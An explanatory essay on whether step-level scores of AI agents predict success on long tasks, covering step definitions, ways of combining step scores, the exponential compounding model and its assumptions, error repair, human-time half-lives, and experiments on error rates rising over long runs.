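# Whether step-level metrics capture the long-horizon behaviour of AI agents

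## What counts as a step, and what do agent evaluations record?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and do research, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. Some evaluations score only the end result of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many others score individual actions or intermediate results, then combine those scores into a figure for the agent.

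It is unclear what we can learn about a long run as a whole from a figure of that kind. An agent can get nearly every step right and still produce a useless file, or make repeated mistakes and recover. Part of the problem is arithmetic, and part has to be studied by experiment. An older philosophical dispute underlies both parts, over whether an activity loses something when it is divided into units.

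### The agent loop and its log

An agent works in a loop. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes each step as one in which the agent reasons about the current state, issues an action such as a block of code or a tool call, and receives an observation. For example, an agent repairing a failing program runs the tests, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, edits a line and runs the tests again. The agent chooses each action based on what the last one returned, so the sequence is not fixed in advance. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or steps.

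Software around the model keeps a log of all this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, calls the log a transcript (many papers call it a trajectory) and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If a flight-booking agent finishes by writing that it has booked the flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, found that grading only the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems it compared, relative to a stricter grade that also checked the agent's actions and the resulting state.

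The structure of an agent's log depends partly on how an engineer has set up the tracing software, as Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, a paper from the evaluation company Deepchecks. The software stores a run as nested "spans", each covering one unit of activity such as a model call or a tool call. The engineer has therefore made some choices about what counts as a unit before any grader reads the log.

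### Units of counting

Researchers can measure an agent's run in tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time), tool calls, turns, checkpoints or whole tasks. A turn is one exchange with the model and may contain several tool calls; a checkpoint is an intermediate result that earns partial credit. Papers define a "step" differently. In *AgentCompass* (2026), a step is a full cycle of model output, tool call and returned observation. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts the thought, the action and the result as separate steps, though an earlier scheme had counted them together as one iteration. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a step is one message from the agent. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines the length of a run as the total number of tokens in its actions. The same log can therefore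 have three times as many steps in one study as in another.

Changing the unit can also change how agents rank by run length. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 tasks, each of which was to get the software behind a published research paper running on a bare machine. It measured average run length in agent steps, in shell commands (instructions typed at a command line) and in sub-commands (the separate parts of a chained shell command).

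| Model | Steps | Shell commands | Sub-commands | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 | 47.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 | 11.8% |

Grok has the shortest runs when counted in steps, but longer runs than Gemini when counted in sub-commands, because it packs many operations into each command. Some of Gemini's steps arose because it set a time limit on only 2% of its commands, while GPT-5.3-Codex set one on all of them. As a result, the shell tool often stopped waiting before Gemini's command had finished, which lengthened the run without adding any work. A step count therefore reflects an agent's habits with its tools as well as the amount of work it has done. It is also a poor guide to success, since Wang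 and colleagues found that the best model had neither the longest nor the shortest runs.

Evaluators who agree on what counts as a step may still number the steps differently. *AgentAtlas* (2026) had models name the step at which a run went irrecoverably wrong, and their accuracy rose a good deal when the scoring accepted answers that were off by one step. The paper attributes this to some models naming the observation in which the error surfaced, while the answer key listed the decision that had caused it.

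### The basic metrics

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model has a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. Each turn supplies one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The paper defines a step as one look-up and addition.

Step accuracy is the share of samples in which the update from one step to the next is correct, whether or not the running total was correct beforehand. If the true total is 40, the model has 38, and the next number is 5, an answer of 43 counts as a correct step even though the total should be 45. Turn accuracy applies the same test to a whole turn. Task accuracy is the share of samples with no mistakes over a given number of steps. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, which Sinha and colleagues normally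 set at 50%. It is measured in steps, unlike the better-known time horizon, which measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

Most agent benchmarks report the task success rate, which is a looser measure than task accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines this rate as the share of tasks on which the agent reaches the specified goal state, typically according to an automatic check of a database, files or a set of tests. An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it can succeed by this measure and fail by task accuracy. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their metric gives no credit for self-correction. Calculating either task accuracy or the task success rate by multiplying step accuracies requires further assumptions about how errors behave.

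Any step-level metric has two parts, a score for each step and a rule for combining the scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) writes this as $R = A(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T)$, where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $A$ is the combining rule, usually a sum or a mean. With a sum, an agent can raise its score by taking more steps, so *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that operate computers, averages its step scores. But a mean can favour an agent that gives up early. Fan and colleagues collected runs from five models and found that Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to abandon hard tasks early, which left it fewer opportunities to add errors.

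With a product or a minimum, one low step score is enough to give the whole run a low score. *AdaRubric* (2026) recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where any failed step should disqualify the run. All of these rules give the same result regardless of the order of the scores. Other rules depend on order, such as taking only the last score or using a "streak" rule like the one in *Grounding the Score* (2026), in which each correct step adds the length of the current unbroken series of correct steps and each error subtracts one.

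The right rule for combining step scores depends on what a score means. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution. If the score is the probability that the step is correct, a product or a minimum is reasonable. But developers train some of these models on how often solutions continued from a given step reach the right answer. Such a score is already a forecast of whether the final answer will be right. Forecasts from different steps of one solution depend on each other, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using the last score worked better for these models, but worse for models trained on direct judgments of each step.

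### One run, scored several ways

Suppose a clerk asks an agent, over four messages, to prepare a file of revenue by region. In the first turn the agent lists the contents of a folder, opens a price list and opens the order records. In the second it runs a script to price each order. The script fails on a misspelt column name, so the agent corrects the spelling, runs the script again and inspects the output. In the third turn it adds up the orders by region and checks the regional figures against the grand total. In the fourth it writes the file and reads it back. The agent has made ten tool calls. The file is wrong because the folder held two price lists and the agent opened the out-of-date one.

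The agent's score depends on whether we count calls, turns or tasks, and all three counts are correct. It scores 9/10 on calls if a call passes when it runs without an error, and 4/4 on turns if a turn passes when it ends with no error message outstanding. It scores 0/1 on tasks.

The figure also depends on how the step scores are combined. For nine ones and a zero, the mean is 0.9, the product and the minimum are both 0, and the last value is 1. The product matches the task's failure only by coincidence. Because the script failed once, the product would have been 0 even if the agent had opened the right price list.

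The score also depends on the test of correctness, even when the unit and the rule stay fixed. Applied to this setting, Sinha and colleagues' definition gives two bad updates, the wrong price list and the failed script. Every other call is right given what preceded it, so the score is 8/10. Fan and colleagues use a stricter convention, under which every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something independent of it. Only listing the folder and opening the order records then count as correct, so the score is 2/10. Their reason is fair (an annotator should not credit work built on an error), but two papers can both report the share of correct steps and mean very different things by it.

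### Why evaluators score steps

Step scores have practical advantages over a verdict on the whole task. Many are cheap to produce. A short program can check that an agent called a required tool with permitted parameters, and Anthropic lists such checks as fast, objective and reproducible. But Zhang and colleagues call the cost of human labels prohibitive for reasoning steps. Each run also yields many step scores. Fan and colleagues obtained 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 runs, although steps within a run share a history and so are not independent observations.

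The better reason to record steps is that they help evaluators find faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and had a language model look for them. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the request and the reply could not tell the faulty runs from the clean ones. With the full log and an instruction to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. The test favoured step-level checking because each fault was confined to one step by design.

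Step labels can also help in choosing between attempts. Fan and colleagues collected eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of research questions that require web search and other tools. For all five models they tried, choosing first by predicted outcome and then by step labels beat choosing by predicted outcome alone, by 1.9 to 15 percentage points.

None of this requires the agent to follow a prescribed path. Anthropic advises against grading agents on whether they follow a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

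### What a list of step scores can settle

A more exact question about step-level metrics is which facts about a run someone can recover from its step scores, and which depend on order, on history or on the whole run. A fact is recoverable if it must be the same for any two runs with the same list of scores. The number of failed calls is recoverable, and so is the position of the first failure if the evaluator has kept the list and not just its mean. In the revenue example, success is not recoverable. If the agent had opened the current price list and changed nothing else, the ten call scores would have been the same, but the file would have been right.

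A better grader might have marked down the call that opened the wrong list, but it would have needed information that the call itself does not contain, such as which list was current. I think the disagreement is mostly about how much information a step score should use. A score can draw on the step alone, on everything before it, or on the entire run. The more it draws on, the less the success of "step-level" scoring has to do with dividing the run into steps.

 

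Some scores depend on the history of the run. *TRACE*, the framework in *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), counts a thought as a hallucination when the evidence from earlier steps does not support it, and averages the result over the run. It can score efficiency only after the run ends, because it measures the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needed.

Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find some figures in a YouTube video and eventually invented them. Checks on single spans detected a malformed tool call that measures taken across the run missed. Only the measures across the run detected the poor retrieval and the repeated use of failing tools. Both kinds of check detected the invented answer. This single illustrative case shows that such faults exist, but not how common they are.

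Step scores may still predict whether a run succeeds, even though they do not determine it. In Fan and colleagues' data, 82.3% of steps were correct in successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, against 25.5% in failed runs. On BFCL, a test of tool calling, the figures were 91.8% and 64.3%, so most steps were correct even in failed runs. The way the dataset labels dependent steps probably widens both gaps, since one early mistake can make many later labels negative.

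For some tasks, the complete record of actions and observations does not fully determine the outcome. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took runs from AgentClinic, a simulation of medical diagnosis, and had the agents repeat only the final diagnosis ten times from the evidence they had already gathered. The diagnosis changed often enough that even an ideal predictor working from the record would rank a successful run above a failed one only 89% to 95% of the time. The paper finds no such limit on BFCL or on τ²-Bench, a test based on customer-service conversations, where the final state of the environment determines success.

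## When can success on a long task be calculated from success on its steps?

The usual way to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task is to multiply its chances of getting each step right. By this estimate, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Some researchers have used this calculation to argue that language models cannot be reliable over long outputs, and others to argue that tiny gains in accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Both arguments depend on assumptions about how errors behave. When those assumptions fail, agents with the same step accuracy can have almost any success rate on the whole task.

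### The simple model

Let $p$ be the probability that an agent gets a step right. The simple model assumes that $p$ is the same at every step, that an error at one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and that the task succeeds only if every step is right. The probability of success over $t$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{t \text{ times}} = p^t.$$

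The same equation gives the horizon length $H_s$ at a chosen success level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha and colleagues round the result up to a whole number of steps, as the table below does.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
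| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 224 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same result for an error rate $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ and adds that $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ never exceeds $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The two are nearly equal when errors are rare, so the 50% horizon is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

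### Two readings of the same formula

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lengthens the horizon about tenfold. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because, when accuracy $p$ is already high, a small gain $\Delta p$ adds about $\frac{\ln 2}{(1-p)^2}\,\Delta p$ steps to the 50% horizon, and the same gain adds more steps as $p$ approaches 1. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point, which could look like a plateau on a benchmark of short questions, but its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

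A model has to halve its error rate per step each time it doubles its horizon, so the gains in accuracy shrink, from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as progress on single steps slows, but this growth is not guaranteed, because each halving of the error rate may be harder to achieve than the last.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was also at Meta at the time, argued that the probability of a language model's answer being correct shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. He made the argument in slides for the NYU debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023) and has repeated it since. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defined $e$ as the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability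 $(1-e)^n$. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A later version of the slide, reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, states the condition that errors are independent.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, applies the formula with each token as a step and calculates that an error rate of 1% would spoil half of all answers within about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that current models write coherent texts of many pages. This observation rules out a token error rate near 1% but not the formula itself, because at an error rate of one in 100,000 it would take about 69,000 tokens to spoil half of all answers. Miranda accepts the algebra and argues that the real dispute is over the assumptions.

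### Are all steps necessary and equally hard?

The formula requires that the task succeed if and only if every step is right. But agents often take steps that the outcome does not depend on. An agent that opens the wrong file, sees that it is irrelevant and closes it has made an error with almost no effect on the task.

Arbuzov and colleagues apply this idea to tokens. They distinguish "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, their model is

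$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the others. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. Suppose, then, that 90 tokens in a text of 1,000 are key, that the model gets 1% of these wrong, and that it makes no other mistakes. The whole text is correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried the same risk.

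That is a large difference, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, success still decays exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler curve by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grew with the logarithm of length, success would fall as a power of length, and if it stopped growing, success would level off. Their evidence does little to establish this assumption, since we would also expect a steady share of 5% to 10% across studies if key tokens grew in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

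Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose that 98 of a task's 100 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each have a 50% chance. Average step accuracy is still 99%, but the agent completes the task 25% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if every step had a 99% chance. For independent steps with a given average accuracy, task success is highest when all the steps are equally hard. Raising the average to the power $t$ therefore overstates success on tasks that depend on a few hard decisions, provided that every step is necessary.

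### Are errors independent and permanent?

The remaining assumptions are that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. The table compares three agents that each make errors on 1% of their steps.

| How the errors behave | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 37% | 0.004% |
| Independent, nine in ten repaired | 90% | 37% |
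| All in one run out of ten, never repaired | 90% | 90% |

If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 and repairs nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing a 100-step task without lasting damage is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. This assumes that repairs take no extra steps and come before the error does any harm. At the same average error rate, all the errors might instead fall in one run out of ten, perhaps because the agent misread the request at the start. That run would have about ten errors per 100 steps, and the other nine runs would have no errors.

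The agents all have a step accuracy of 99% and a 90% success rate over 100 steps, but they have very different success rates over 1,000 steps. Repair at a fixed rate makes the exponential decay in success ten times slower, while clustering of this kind removes the decay. An evaluator who knew only the step accuracy and the success rate over 100 steps could not tell which pattern an agent would follow.

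If an agent never repairs its errors, a step accuracy of 99% is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99% over 100 steps. No run would succeed if every run contained exactly one error, at a random step, while 99% of runs would succeed if one run in 100 were wrong at every step and the rest were perfect. The simple model gives 37% because it assumes that errors occur independently.

There is a version of the product that does not need independence. If $C_i$ is the event that step $i$ is correct, then

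$$P(\text{no errors}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(C_i \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

Each factor in the product is the accuracy of a step given that all the earlier steps were right. Evaluators don't usually report this. Step accuracy as Sinha and colleagues define it also counts steps taken after a mistake, so a few bad runs can lower it without changing the accuracy of the good ones. An evaluator could measure the right factors by looking only at runs that are still free of errors, but their product is the share of runs with no errors, which the evaluator could have counted directly. The calculation saves work only if accuracy measured on short runs or isolated steps also holds on long runs, and Sinha and colleagues found that it did not in their running-total task.

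A reply to LeCun in the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise over an answer. LeCun's definition of $e$ can allow for this, because a wrong estimate doesn't take the answer outside the set of correct answers if a reader would accept the corrected version. But $e$ is then the rate of errors that the model fails to repair, which can't be measured by counting visible mistakes. It may also differ between the start and end of an answer.

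Miranda proposes to model repair directly. At each step the system is either on track or off track, with a fixed chance $e$ of falling off and a fixed chance $r$ of getting back on. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.10$, this settles at about 91% and stays there. Here every error can be repaired at any later step, whereas in the table one in ten of the second agent's errors is permanent. Even a small share of permanent errors brings back the exponential decay. Miranda suggests fitting both kinds of curve to data from models paired with a program that checks their work, but reports no results.

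The answer depends a good deal on the task. An agent editing code can usually undo a bad change after the tests fail, but one that has sent a payment to the wrong account may be unable to get the money back.

### A task where the calculation worked

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around the formula's assumptions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of making every move correctly is practically zero.

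Their system gives each move to a fresh call to the model, which receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It then samples several answers and accepts the first one that leads every rival by $k$ votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, the accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the error rate for a move falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle rises to about 99.9%. With $k = 2$, that chance would be about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

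Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves, chose GPT-4.1 mini (a small model from OpenAI), and calculated that $k = 3$ was enough for a 95% chance of success. They then ran the whole puzzle, and the system completed it without an error. One success is weak evidence about whether the true probability was 95% or 80%, but it does test whether there were any moves on which the model was more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Voting fails on such moves, and a single failure would have spoiled the run.

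Even in this setting, errors were not fully independent. In an earlier test on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate attempts. But in the full run, if every move had been equally likely to go wrong, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

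The calculation worked because the design enforced most of the formula's assumptions. Each call received a correct position as long as the previous votes had been right, so the model never worked from a long history that contained its own mistakes. Every move was necessary, and the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given and left open how a system could find a good division for other tasks.

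### Human minutes in place of steps

Most work does not come divided into moves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids counting steps by measuring a task's length in the time a person needs for it. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and related fields. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, meaning that each further minute of human time carries the same chance of failure, given no failure so far. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is then

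$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The curve $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the same as $p^t$, where $p = e^{-\lambda}$ is the probability of success on one minute of work. The 50% horizon is $\ln 2/\lambda$, which Ord calls the agent's half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 25% chance of completing two eight-hour days of work.

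Under this model, the predicted success rate does not depend on how an evaluator divides the task. An hour of work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces, because $e^{-60\lambda} = (e^{-10\lambda})^6$. The model measures task length in human time, so an agent cannot change it by packing more operations into each command. But the model assumes that an hour of one kind of work is as risky for the agent as an hour of another. Ord notes that some tasks take people a moment but defeat AI systems, while others, such as rote mathematics, take people a very long time but are easy for machines.

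The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. Solving $e^{-\lambda T_q} = q$ for the horizon $T_q$ at success level $q$ gives $T_q = -\ln q/\lambda$. The hazard rate cancels when we divide by the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_q}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 of it, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. The last two match the step counts in the simple model because a task at the 50% horizon is equivalent to 69 pieces that each succeed 99% of the time. Ord rounds these fractions to 1/70 and 1/700. (One version of his paper prints 1/70 for both, evidently a misprint, since the copy on Ord's own website has 1/700.)

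Ord could check only the 80% figure against data. The best agent in METR's tests in early 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while Ord's model predicts 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at about 19 minutes. Ord thought the gap was within the margin of error. We would also expect a gap in this direction if the hazard rate fell during a task, and Ord has since come to think that it probably does, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

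The predictions for higher levels of reliability were pure extrapolation. A half-life of 59 minutes implies a 99% horizon of 51 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of five seconds. METR estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord used this rate to calculate that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. An error in either the constant hazard rate assumption or the doubling time would change these delays.

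METR's data on people did not fit a constant hazard rate very well. Human participants succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures. He says the result could also arise because the human figures combine people of different abilities. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weakest would account for most of the failures on short tasks and the strongest for most of the successes on long ones, so the combined success rate would fall more slowly than an exponential.

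## Does an agent's error rate change as a run goes on?

The formula $p^t$ assumes that step 100 is no riskier than step 1. Researchers have tested this mostly on artificial tasks, where a program can check every answer. Models usually made more errors per step as these tasks got longer, but the cause is less clear. The context may have grown too long, it may contain the model's own mistakes, or the later steps may be harder.

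### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to rule out failures caused by a bad plan or missing knowledge. They gave the models the words to look up and a dictionary of their values, which are whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the basic version, each turn names one word. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 100 samples each. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

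All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its samples, so its accuracy on turns with no earlier mistake must have averaged below about 95.5%. Turn accuracy also fell over the run. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to a wrong total, so errors carried forward in the total cannot explain the fall.

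In an ordinary run, a longer history usually contains more mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the mistakes lower accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones. They chose what share were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the number of earlier turns stayed the same, any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

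Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

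This is stronger evidence than a record of natural runs would be, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors. In natural runs, some samples may be harder than others throughout. Later mistakes would then tend to follow earlier ones even if the earlier ones did not cause them.

### The effect of thinking

Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. With this mode on, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

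Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train thinking models with rewards for getting the answer right, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each turn more independently. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped an ordinary model too, which supports the second reason. That fix works for a running sum because the latest total contains all the model needs from earlier turns, but few real tasks are like this. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the thinking Qwen3 models often made mistakes in the rechecking itself.

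The running-sum experiment does not show whether the result extends beyond Qwen3 and beyond sums, which matters because many agents now use models with a thinking mode.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured the most words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. These models are from 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on 2026 models. The test also checks only the final total, so the results do not show whether the error rate changed during the sum. A constant error rate of about one in 10,000 steps would produce GPT-5's result, but so would a rate that started lower and rose.

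### Longer tasks and later steps

Accuracy falls with length even if the error rate is constant. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that every model it tested copied long sequences less accurately than short ones, which by itself is compatible with $p^t$. To test whether the error rate changes, we need to know whether accuracy falls faster than $p^t$ predicts.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. It gave five models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, three repetitive tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a small multiplication table). The models had no access to tools. For most lengths, each model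 attempted 100 problems.

On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate allows. It stayed close to perfect on short problems and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 items. One curve that fits this pattern is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $\beta_0$ is the error rate on very short problems, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added item. The error rate is constant if $\alpha = 1$. The fitted values were between 1.003 and 1.10, which is enough to cause a collapse because the factor is raised to the power $N-1$. Other curves fitted about as well, so the data support a faster-than-exponential fall but not this exact formula.

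The error rate must have risen with the length of the task, because a mixture of easy and hard problems cannot explain the result. Such a mixture makes success fall more slowly than exponentially, as may have happened with METR's human participants.

This does not show that the models made more errors towards the end, because Hou and colleagues scored only whole answers. Their $\alpha$ depends on the total length of the problem, not on an item's position in it. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of error on every item of a 100-item string because the string is long, while another's chance of error rises steadily from 0% on the first item to 2% on the last. Each gets about 37% of the strings right. The researchers take their result to mean that earlier steps affect later ones, but a model that makes more errors on long inputs from the first item onwards would give the same curve.

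Two models also solved the Pauli problems in pieces and then joined the results. This should make no difference if the error rate is constant, but the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the problems right rose from about 80 items to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less when the answer had to include an overall factor that depends on the whole string, because it joined correct pieces wrongly about a fifth of the time. Dividing a task can therefore lower the error rate on each part, but it adds a joining step that can also fail.

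Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar pattern in puzzles where a model must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If every move carried the same risk of error, we would expect about 47% at 30 moves. The paper models the extra drop as an error rate that rises with each step. But puzzles that need more moves are also harder to plan. The researchers estimated the error rates from overall accuracy, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how often a step fails when all the earlier ones are right.

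### Which part of a step goes wrong?

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored each part of every step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, it had to state how many records it had processed so far. It then had to either copy the record's code and add two numbers or, if the code had appeared before, report a duplicate. The model's own answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the ledger 20 times on each of two machines.

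| Part of the step | What happened over 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Counting the records | No errors in 8,000 steps on either machine |
| Copying the code and adding the numbers | About 0.4% to 0.5% errors per step throughout, on the first machine |
| Recognising duplicates | Chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, on the first machine |

Late in the ledger, some codes repeated a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could not happen near the start. The rise in duplicate errors therefore does not mean that the model got worse at the same job. For codes that had appeared only 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. False alarms also increased, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model had by then seen many more codes that it could confuse with a new one.

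Self-conditioning might also have contributed, since earlier mistakes stayed in the context. But when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rise remained. This check is weak because it relies on five late errors on each machine.

The counting looked completely reliable until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, as a badly tuned search or memory system might do. The count then went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, while errors in copying and adding did not clearly change. Testing the model's counting on a clean ledger would not have revealed this problem.

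In a further test, Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was too high by 10. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition of step accuracy, every later count was correct, because each was one more than the last. The model carried one error forward without making new ones, so by that definition the runs don't show self-conditioning. Fan and colleagues' stricter convention would mark all of those counts as wrong. The error rate in the same run could therefore stay flat or jump to 100%, depending on the definition.

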